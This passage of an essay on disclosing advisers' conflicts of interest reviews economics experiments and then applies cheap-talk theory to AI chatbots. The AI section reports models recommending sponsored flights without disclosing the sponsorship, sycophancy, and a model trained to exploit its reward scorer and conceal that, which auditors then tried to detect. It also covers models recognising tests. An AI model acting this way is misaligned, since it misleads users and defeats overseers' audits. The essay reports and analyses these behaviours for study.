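The clients were slower to understand it. When pay was hidden, both recommendations were right about 66% of the time, yet clients followed recommendations of A 52% of the time and recommendations of B 72% of the time. They suspected the biased advisers but not the unbiased ones. When they knew that the adviser favoured A, they were too suspicious. A recommendation of A was right 68% of the time, and a client who cared only about average earnings would have followed it that often. The clients followed it only 45% of the time.

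At these rates, a client who responded to the advice as well as possible would earn an average of $7.18 a round when pay was hidden. When pay was public, the client would earn $9.01 with an unbiased adviser and $7.69 with a biased one, or $8.35 on average. Without advice, the client would earn $6.25. Hiding the pay therefore removed more than half of the value of the advice, even for a client who made no mistakes.

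Chung and Harbaugh treat each of their four sessions as one observation because the players in a session learned from one another. The changes in the advisers' behaviour appeared in all four sessions, but four sessions are too few to settle whether clients failed to discount B. Everyone also played the versions in the same order, so biased advisers may have lied more under hidden pay partly because they had already practised.

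In the last version, the adviser had no bias between the projects and the client knew this, but B was worth only $5 to the client even when it was the better project. Even without a conflict of interest, advisers falsely recommended A in 62% of cases, because clients were more willing to accept it.

### A strategic failure and a psychological one

Disclosure helped in this game. It hurt the patients whose doctors might lean either way, but that harm came from strategic behavior, not mistakes, and it can't arise in Chung and Harbaugh's game. Suppose half of the advisers earn $8 from A and $6 from B, and the other half earn the reverse. If the client can't tell them apart, recommendations of A and B look equally suspicious, so every selfish adviser recommends whichever project pays the adviser more. The client learns nothing and expects to earn $6.25. If each adviser's pay is public, the client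 expects to earn $8.54.

Opposite biases couldn't cancel in this experiment as the doctors' biases did, because the advisers' pay didn't depend on which project was better, and there was no project halfway between A and B. The experiment therefore supports the theory of comparative advice without contradicting Li and Madarász.

Disclosure can also fail for psychological reasons. The decision maker may not know how much to discount biased advice, or may find it hard to disregard a number after hearing it. The adviser may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. These failures could occur even where disclosure should help according to the theory.

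### Guessing the value of coins in a jar

The best-known evidence for a psychological failure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the design and results in detail. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars, and the others advised them. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

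An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing for an error above $5. In one group, advisers earned money on the same scale, and the estimators knew it. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Estimators in one of these two groups did not know about this conflict, while those in the other read a note about it in large bold type under the advice.

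| Average per jar | Aligned adviser | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

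Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators allowed for some of this increase. The gap between the suggestion and the guess widened from $5.17 to $7.64, though this change could be due to chance. The estimators' errors grew by about 30%, a statistically clear increase. Their earnings fell by about a fifth, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

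Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. One is strategic exaggeration, where an adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice inflates it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, where an adviser feels less guilty about misleading someone who knows of the conflict. According to Cain and colleagues, the estimators lost out because they did not discount the advice enough.

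Cain describes a separate experiment with 112 students that shows how hard such discounting can be. The students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from a person who was trying to make them answer too high, and others read that the number was random. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and none of the warnings had a significant effect.

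The coin-jar results are less simple than this explanation suggests, because the average guess under disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. Most people underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so the inflated advice happened to correct the average. Cain also measured errors against what aligned advisers privately believed the jars were worth. By that standard, estimators guessed too high, and disclosure still increased their errors, from $4.52 to $6.20.

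Part of the loss may not have been the estimators' fault, because advisers' exaggerations varied more when the conflict was disclosed. With disclosure, advisers added an average of $7.10 to their own estimates, with a standard deviation of $6.35. When the conflict was hidden, the average was $3.32 and the standard deviation $4.10. Subtracting $7.10 from every recommendation would have corrected the average exaggeration but not the variation, since an estimator couldn't tell an adviser who had added $1 from one who had added $13.

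Standard theory also predicts that advice would have been nearly useless once the conflict was disclosed. An adviser earned the most when the guess was at least $5 too high, on a range of $20. That corresponds to a bias of about 1/4 on the scale used for the computer shop, and a known bias of that size leaves only babbling. The comparison is rough because the experiment didn't use squared errors. Even so, poor advice under disclosure isn't proof of a psychological effect.

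### The same question with house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore then ran a study to remove some of these problems, in which 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. Everyone received detailed information about each house, and advisers also saw tax assessments and the prices of similar homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and before the third and fourth rounds both learned the true price of the previous house. Advisers had to write the disclosure by hand to make it hard to miss.

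| Average per house | Aligned, hidden | Aligned, disclosed | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's guess | $202,529 | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Amount by which the estimator discounted the advice | $614 | $805 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.86 | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

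The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly more, by about $14,000. But advisers raised their suggestions by about $19,000, and estimators' earnings fell by more than a third. The average guess also rose, though not by enough to rule out chance. Feedback about the true prices didn't noticeably reduce the harm, but two rounds may have been too few.

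Estimators who knew nothing about their adviser's pay discounted aligned advice by only $614, no more than those who knew the adviser was aligned, so they seem to have trusted advisers by default. The jar and house experiments therefore compare people who were warned about a bias with people who were not. Li and Madarász instead compare a decision maker who knows the adviser's bias with one who knows only the odds of each possible bias, so the jar and house experiments can't confirm or refute their strategic result.

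The experiments address a practical question, since many patients and small investors have never thought about their adviser's incentives. The small traders who took analysts' ratings literally behaved much like the estimators in these experiments. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced decision makers, such as institutional investors, who know how much to discount the advice.

### Do advisers feel licensed to lie?

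An adviser who exaggerates more after disclosure may expect the decision maker to discount the advice, or may feel less guilty about exaggerating. The coin-jar and house-price results can't separate these motives, because both lead to higher suggestions. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, therefore examined the two mechanisms in separate studies. On a seven-point scale of how unethical it was to exaggerate, advisers' average rating fell from 5.4 without disclosure to 3.6 with it. Ismayilov (2015), in *Essays on Promises, Trust and Disclosure*, reports these figures in a chapter written with Jan Potters.

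That chapter contains a direct check on moral licensing, first published as Ismayilov and Potters (2013), *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. The adviser knows what options A and B would pay each party, and says which is better for the decision maker. In one version, A pays the adviser 8 and the decision maker 3, while B pays each of them 6. In a version with a stronger conflict, A pays the adviser 15 and the decision maker 5, and B pays the reverse. The decision maker never sees their own payoffs, and sees the adviser's only under disclosure.

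Suppose the adviser gains D if the decision maker chooses A rather than B. Let p be the probability that the decision maker chooses A after the false message "A is better for you", and let q be the probability of choosing A after the true message "B is better for you". If lying also has a moral cost c, the adviser lies when

(p − q)D ≥ c.

An adviser who expects decision makers to follow either message three times in four has p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. The expected benefit of lying is 1 in the first version, where D is 2, and 5 in the second, where D is 10. Strategic considerations change p and q, and moral licensing lowers c. Ismayilov and Potters asked each adviser to guess how decision makers would respond to each message, which let them look for a change in c after accounting for those guesses.

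In the experiment, 170 students at Tilburg University each played twice, with a different partner each time. The share of advisers who lied was 9 percentage points higher with disclosure in the version with the weaker conflict and 2 points higher in the version with the stronger conflict, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Advisers didn't expect decision makers to react strongly to the disclosure. Ismayilov and Potters found no evidence of moral licensing, and mistrust was about as common with disclosure as without it.

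In another treatment, decision makers could choose whether to see the adviser's payoffs, and the adviser knew their choice. Decision makers asked to see the payoffs in 55 of 72 cases. These requests had no detectable effect on lying, although an adviser might have taken one as a sign of distrust and felt even freer to lie.

The main comparison included only 18 pairs of participants under nondisclosure and 31 under disclosure. The researchers calculated that, even after adding the cases where decision makers could choose, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lying from 44% to 66%. They could easily have missed a smaller increase.

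The disclosure was also a weaker warning than the one in the coin-jar study. Decision makers learned which option the adviser preferred, but since they couldn't see their own payoffs, they didn't learn that the other option was better for them. Advisers also had to either tell the truth or lie outright, while those in the coin-jar study could exaggerate a little more. A warning might make exaggeration feel more acceptable without making advisers more willing to tell an outright lie. The result therefore casts doubt on moral licensing as a general effect of disclosure, but doesn't show that it was absent from the earlier experiments.

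This game has only two options, so it cannot produce the finer and coarser messages that drive Li and Madarász's result. Testing that result would require advisers who may lean in either direction, decision makers who know the odds of each, and a range of actions between the extremes. Researchers could also replace the advisers with a computer that followed the equilibrium strategy. Decision makers would then face an adviser without a conscience, and any further loss would come from their own mistakes.

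### Pressure to follow advice one doesn't trust

In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in six experiments that disclosing a conflict of interest could reduce trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it. For example, a patient who learns that the doctor earns a fee for a treatment may feel obliged to help the doctor earn it. In *The Paradox of Disclosure*, Sah concludes that disclosure often makes people more likely to follow biased advice.

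Sah and colleagues found four ways to reduce this pressure:

- someone other than the adviser makes the disclosure;
- the adviser and decision maker don't both know that the other knows about it;
- the decision maker can change their mind later;
- the decision maker can decide in private.

In the game-theoretic models, the decision maker cares only about choosing the right action, so only the shared knowledge among these changes would matter for a single decision. Someone who also wants to avoid disappointing the adviser might accept a treatment they distrust because of the disclosure, yet may still have judged the advice correctly. This mechanism differs from insufficient discounting and needs a different remedy. Better information about the size of the bias might help people discount the advice, but it wouldn't make refusing easier.

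In the jar and house studies, this pressure did not appear to outweigh the estimators' distrust. At least in the house study, they moved further from the advice after disclosure. But estimators in both studies knew their advisers only by a code and didn't have to reject a recommendation face to face.

Many experiments on disclosure also pair a conflict of interest with bad advice. Sah and Feiler (2020) point out in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* that the advisers in Sah's earlier work recommended an inferior lottery. Many professionals say that conflicted advisers more often give honest, high-quality advice. If so, discounting advice more heavily after disclosure could hurt the decision maker, but it would look like a success in an experiment where the advice is always bad.

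### Competition, feedback and realism

Outside the laboratory, an adviser who exaggerates may lose clients. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin jars again but added reputations. Advisers wanted clients to overestimate the value of a particular jar. Deck and Tracy report that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Competition did not stop real stock analysts from inflating their ratings, but a client in the laboratory can check the value of a jar far more easily than an investor can judge whether a bad recommendation was dishonest or unlucky.

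Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed experiments with conflicting results. In some, feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure. Cain and Banker argue that many of the favourable results come from artificial settings, where it is unrealistically clear that the disclosing adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, so the patient can't treat the disclosure as proof of a lie and doesn't know how much to discount the recommendation.

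This objection also applies to Chung and Harbaugh's experiment. Their advisers knew for certain which project was better, and the clients knew this, so a false recommendation could only be deliberate. Clients who knew about the bias discounted the advice more than they needed to. The original studies that found harm, which Cain also co-wrote, have some of the same problem, since their advisers knew that a higher guess would earn them more. But those advisers were less certain of the truth, and their private estimates were slightly higher when they had a reason to inflate their advice. The difference could have been due to chance, but it is consistent with some advisers having begun to believe their own exaggerations.

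### Honest advisers whom nobody quite believes

Most of these experiments concern advisers who could gain by misleading people. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studied advisers who wanted exactly what the decision maker wanted but couldn't prove it.

In Ballyk's game, a seed lies in one of three pots in a row, and the decision maker tries to turn on the sprinkler nearest to it. The seed has a 45% chance of being in pot 1, a 35% chance of being in pot 2 and a 20% chance of being in pot 3. The decision maker and the adviser each earn $16 for the right sprinkler, $13 for one that is one pot away and $10 for one that is two pots away. Sprinkler 1 comes on unless the decision maker accepts a recommendation to switch. The recommendation has a 1/3 chance of coming from the adviser, who knows where the seed is. Otherwise it comes from a computer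 that always recommends sprinkler 3.

Suppose the human advisers are honest. In 30% of all rounds, the decision maker then receives a recommendation of sprinkler 3 and the seed is in pot 1. In another 20%, the recommendation is the same but the seed is in pot 3. Switching loses $6 in the first case and gains $6 in the second, so the decision maker should refuse. The decision maker should accept a recommendation of sprinkler 2, because it can come only from a human adviser. A human adviser who sees the seed in pot 3 therefore does best to recommend sprinkler 2.

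When the seed is in pot 3, the decision maker and the adviser would both earn $16 if the decision maker knew that the adviser was human. If the adviser's identity is hidden, they earn $13 when the adviser recommends sprinkler 2, and $10 when the adviser recommends sprinkler 3 and the decision maker refuses. Hiding the adviser's motives therefore has a strategic cost of $3, even if both reason perfectly, and the adviser's mistake of recommending sprinkler 3 costs another $3.

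Ballyk ran the game for 20 rounds with 136 participants at the University of Toronto. On average, 70% of decision makers accepted sprinkler 2 and refused sprinkler 3, as the theory predicts. The advisers did worse. In the first round, 63% told the exact truth in every case and only 21% used the best strategy. After every round, the advisers learned how their partner would have responded to each recommendation, yet only 45% used the best strategy in the last round, and more than a third never used it.

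Ballyk's next test makes it unlikely that a dislike of lying explains this. In one further round, advisers could choose a separate set of recommendations for each way the decision maker might respond. For a decision maker who would accept sprinkler 2 and refuse sprinkler 3, 78% of advisers now chose the best strategy. Most were willing to recommend the wrong sprinkler for the decision maker's benefit and could work out when to do it. They had failed to consider the decision maker's response when they weren't prompted to.

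Before four of the rounds in a second experiment with 130 participants, Ballyk asked advisers to predict what most decision makers would do. The share who predicted correctly rose from 60% in the first round to 88% in the nineteenth. The share of advisers who used the best strategy was between 36% and 84% higher than in the same round of the first experiment. Advisers who predicted correctly were about 45 percentage points more likely to use the best strategy than those who didn't.

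After some practice, Chung and Harbaugh's unbiased advisers lied at a similar rate, falsely recommending the less suspicious project about half the time. Their lies won them clients but made the advice less informative, whereas Ballyk's advisers could use a false recommendation to help the decision maker. In both experiments, many unbiased advisers kept telling the truth when, in theory, they should have lied. Their honesty protected the clients in Chung and Harbaugh's game but cost both players money in Ballyk's.

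## AI advisers whose trained objectives are unknown

Ballyk's advisers wanted what their partners wanted but couldn't prove it. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can't easily judge its objectives either, and the company that made it may not know them.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes replies to a user's messages. A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains the model, partly by rewarding some replies over others. A business that builds the model into its own product (the operator) can add a system prompt, instructions that the user doesn't see. The user is the decision maker and the model is the adviser. The bias is any difference that training or the operator creates between the advice the model gives and the advice that would best serve the user.

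### Which way the models lean

Commercial steering is the easiest bias to study, because a researcher can write it into the system prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested giving priority to airlines that paid the company a commission, but didn't require it. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

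Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These models now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date. But the differences between the models' rates suggest that users, like the customer in the computer shop, know the direction of their adviser's bias but not its size.

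The bias also depended on the user. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64% of the time when the request suggested a privileged user and 49% of the time when it suggested a disadvantaged one. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Many models also failed to mention the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, which seldom recommended the sponsored flight, left out the sponsorship 98% of the time.

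*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a less visible kind of steering in a synthetic test, without real shoppers. A shopping assistant can ask mainly about a feature on which the sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully, and a program with no information about the sponsorship then recommends the product that best fits the answers, even if the user cares more about something else. The cheap-talk models leave out this kind of steering because their adviser already knows the state and has no questions to ask.

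Other biases have no fixed direction. A sycophantic model tends to agree with whatever view the user has expressed, so it can push one user's decision up and another's down. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists sycophancy, along with deception, among the common failures that benchmarks now measure.

No study discussed here models sycophancy in the cheap-talk game, but the theory can represent it. Suppose the user has stated a view of 0.5, and the model's preferred action is one fifth of the way from the true state to that view. This action is 0.26 when the state is 0.2, and 0.74 when the state is 0.8. If the user knows about this bias, the most informative equilibrium has four messages, with cuts at 0.083, 0.5 and 0.917, and the user's expected loss is 0.0122. The user could avoid this loss by not stating a view, because a model with no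 other bias could then reveal the state exactly.

On political questions, users may not know which side a model favours. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the question of whether an answer might favour a party that has paid the company, or reflect the views of the company's owners. A user who can't tell is like the patient whose doctor may be biased in either direction.

### Language models in the cheap-talk game

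Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models behave like the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's theory. They gave each model the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message without an explanation. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, some stressed honesty, and some did neither. The planned tests covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They used the same 200 states for every model at every level of bias.

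A statistical program replaced the user and learned from a model's messages and the true states how to turn each message into an action. The researchers then scored how much the messages revealed about the state, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The table gives the average score, excluding Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

| Bias, b | Models' score | Score in the best equilibrium |
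|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models' reports were far more informative than the theory predicts. A typical report was the true state plus the model's bias, such as 0.52 for a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, rather than an interval. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A user who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the state. At a bias of 0.12, even a user who took the number literally would have an expected loss of at most 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 in the best equilibrium.

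The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium when the researchers told them how many intervals it had. Given this number, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four other models almost never did. When the researchers gave an impossible number instead, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored it and stated the true equilibrium, which suggests that it had worked out the answer. The other reasoning models almost never did this, so they may only have been applying a familiar formula to whatever number they received.

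Stating intervals usually increased a model's own loss, because the simulated user had already learned to correct for a constant exaggeration and did not become more suspicious. An adviser who adds b to the truth loses only b² with such a user, and loses more with vaguer messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what these models would do if vagueness reduced their loss.

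The experiment doesn't cover users who are unsure of the bias, because the researchers fitted the program separately at each level of bias. The theory shows how much this uncertainty could matter. Suppose a model has a bias of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability and always states the truth plus its bias. A user who knows only the odds has an expected loss of 0.008, while one who knows the bias has a loss of zero. The doctors adapted to what the patient knew, and the expected loss was 0.0087 for a patient who knew only the odds and 0.0308 for one who knew the bias. Disclosure harmed their patients because of how the doctors responded to it, so it can't harm a user whose adviser doesn't respond.

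### An adviser that learns from rewards

An adviser still in training may respond to disclosure, even if nobody has programmed it to be strategic. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an adviser that learns only from the payoffs its messages bring. The paper's example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts and sees what they charge.

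The adviser is a Q-learning algorithm. It keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state, usually sends the message with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries one at random. The state takes one of finitely many evenly spaced values (21 in the simulations). The user knows how the algorithm currently uses each message and responds to each one with the average of the states in which the algorithm sends it.

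When the two parties' interests are aligned, the algorithm learns to give useful advice even if it starts by babbling. Suppose it sends one message slightly more often when the state is 0.8. The user responds to that message with a slightly higher action, which raises the payoff from sending it at 0.8, so the algorithm sends it even more often in that state. Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 states and little enough experimentation, any pattern the algorithm settles on gives the user at least 98% of the possible benefit of advice.

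In the main simulations, the algorithm never reached 100%, even when it started by revealing everything. The user knows that some messages are random, so responds cautiously, with an action closer to 1/2. The algorithm then learns to exaggerate and ends up grouping states together near the ends of the range. Random errors therefore make an unbiased adviser less informative here, although they made a biased adviser slightly more informative in the model of Blume and colleagues.

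Calvano and colleagues prove that the algorithm never settles down if its bias is above a small threshold, which is 0.025 with 21 states. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the algorithm groups the highest states together and reveals the lower ones almost exactly, but the meaning of its messages keeps changing. In each of the lower states, it learns to send the message it had been using for a higher state. It stops sending the lowest message except in random trials, so the user begins to respond to that message with an action near 1/2. The algorithm then adopts the message for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

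In the simulations, both parties did better with this shifting language than in the best equilibrium of the original game. This part of the result is not a theorem, and it depends on the user keeping up with every change. Calvano and colleagues expect a user who adapts more slowly than the algorithm to get less informative advice.

A user who knows what each message currently means doesn't need to know the adviser's bias, so uncertainty about the bias matters only to the algorithm's designer. Reducing the algorithm's random trials very slowly nearly always leads to full revelation when interests are aligned, but it makes the outcome worse for a biased adviser. A designer who isn't sure whether the adviser is biased may therefore prefer to reduce them faster.

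Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of disclosing a model's bias depends on when users learn of it, though neither study tests disclosure. If users learn about the bias after training has ended, they can correct for it without changing the advice. If training continues on their responses, the correction lowers the model's reward, and the model learns to exaggerate more.

### What users do with a warning

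Users may also fail to make the correction. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five language models. The last column of the table gives the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

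| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This disclosure was stronger than the one the coin-jar players received, because it identified the promoted products.

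Users may not have been making a mistake. Sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so someone who saw the label could reasonably have chosen one anyway. The researchers let participants swap their book for $1, and the share who kept it didn't differ significantly between versions. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in all three versions with persuasion, including the one with labels. Some people who were shown the labels evidently hadn't noticed or understood them, or hadn't minded until then.

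A user can also ask the model for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a test in which ten open-source models recommended the sponsored product 47% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the user added a short request for a comparison. For two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. On GPT-4o, the user's request cut the rate from 45% to zero, while the company's most effective system prompt cut it only to 26%. This remedy has no counterpart in the theory, where the decision maker can change how they respond but not how the adviser behaves. It works only against a bias that disappears when someone asks for a comparison.

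### Audits as a form of disclosure

An operator can disclose a sponsorship because it knows about the deal. But even the developer may not know about a bias that comes from training, so someone has to find the bias before anyone can disclose it.

Researchers can test how well auditors discover a model's objective by planting one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and not to reveal that it did so. Several teams then tried to discover the objective by questioning the model, studying its internal workings or searching its training data. The successful teams found most of their evidence in samples of the training data. The team without access to these samples failed, and ordinary users don't have access to them either. Researchers have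 since built *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

The stock-analyst model can be used to roughly estimate the value of an imperfect audit. Suppose half of all AI models are aligned and half have a bias so large that they always send the most favourable message. Suppose also that the audit passes every aligned model but catches only some of the misaligned ones, and that users ignore the models that fail and respond rationally to the rest. These figures come from the theory, not from real audits.

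| Misaligned models caught | Misaligned share of the models that pass | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.0572 |
| Half | 33% | 0.0543 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.0473 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0426 |
| All | 0% | 0.0417 |

An audit that catches half of the misaligned models gives users less than a fifth of the benefit of a perfect audit, and one that catches 90% gives them less than two thirds. Even a few undetected misaligned models make users discount very favourable advice from all the others.

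Outside reviewers of real models depend on what the developer shows them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without the company noticing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluation organisation METR, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

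Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their conclusion about harm is less useful to someone seeking advice, because a model with the wrong objectives could recommend the wrong flight even if it had no dangerous capabilities.

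The *Risk Report* also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's model. In the theory's terms, a model's opinion of its own alignment is cheap talk, because a misaligned model could give the same opinion.

Reviewers have since gained more access. According to the editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still withhold evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research and not misalignment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR had the right to disclose that it had done so.

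A redacted audit is a case of hard evidence. Anthropic said that the redacted material could help its competitors. Readers could assume the worst if developers withheld evidence only to hide bad news, but here, as with the doctor who may have no test result, the silence may have an innocent explanation, so readers can't be sure what was withheld. METR told readers that important evidence existed, but not which conclusion it supported.

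An audit must also examine the version of the adviser that people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compares how ChatGPT and Gemini answered 117 real shopping questions through their public websites and through their APIs, the connections that software developers use. Researchers often audit models through APIs because APIs are easier to control. When the same question was sent both ways moments apart, ChatGPT's website and API had on average only 12% of their source websites in common, and Gemini's had 15%. The study didn't measure commercial bias, but its results mean that a clean audit of the API doesn't show that the public website is unbiased.

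### Where the theory fits badly

The adviser in the theory knows its own bias and acts on it consistently. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had to tell their models what the bias was. Even then, when asked to state each party's ideal action, the reasoning models answered correctly in 41 of 45 tests and the other models in 39 of 60. A bias from training may be a habit with no goal behind it. Users can still correct for such a habit if it is steady, but they can't predict how it will change after disclosure by reasoning from a goal.

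The bias may also vary from one topic or user to another. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, where it could be harder to find and more harmful than expected. It also says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves differently in a test, the audit does not show how it will advise users. Users would also learn little about a model's bias on investments from its good advice about recipes, just as honesty on small matters revealed little about Sobel's enemy.

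Nobody knows how likely an AI adviser is to have each bias. A patient can learn from experience with many doctors how often they are biased in each direction. Users can't learn this about AI models in the same way, because a few companies supply most of the widely used models and each new version may differ from the last. Users will therefore have different opinions about the odds and interpret the same recommendation differently, which is the problem that Miura and Yamashita raised.

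Many people also consult copies of the same model. Suppose its bias is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability and everyone plays the best equilibrium for the doctors' game. Each user's expected loss is 0.0087, the same as with a doctor. But if a thousand patients each see a different doctor, their errors roughly cancel out, while a thousand users of one model all err in the same direction, by 0.08 on average. When the recommendations are about how much of a medicine to stock or how much to invest, errors in one direction could do far more harm than one would expect from the individual losses. A second opinion from another copy doesn't help, since it has the same bias.

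A bias is easier to discover when many users consult copies of the same model. In this example, one user who follows a recommendation from the middle of the range and later learns the true state can tell everyone else which way the model leans. Uncertainty about the direction of the bias could therefore protect the quality of an AI's advice only where outcomes are hard to check or users don't compare them. Real copies are less uniform than in the example, so one user's experience is weaker evidence about what another will see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked chatbots each question three times. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, the chatbot called some product "best" in some answers but not in others.

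A developer can also retrain a model to reduce its bias, which the theory suggests could matter much more than whether the bias is disclosed. In the shop where half of the salespeople had a bias of 0.1 and half had 0.2, hiding the biases reduced the customer's loss by only 4%. Cutting the larger bias to 0.1 and disclosing it would reduce the loss from 0.0458 to 0.0308, or by about a third.

Anthropic reports that when it had Claude train models to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time, Claude improved the scores on the chosen benchmarks in every case without making the models less capable. The company also warns that success in alignment research is very hard to measure. Brokers who had to publish their proportion of "buy" ratings could lower it by relabelling stocks, even if their analysts' motives stayed the same. A developer that trains a model on a published audit could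 likewise raise the model's score without removing the bias, so auditors need tests that the developer hasn't used in training.
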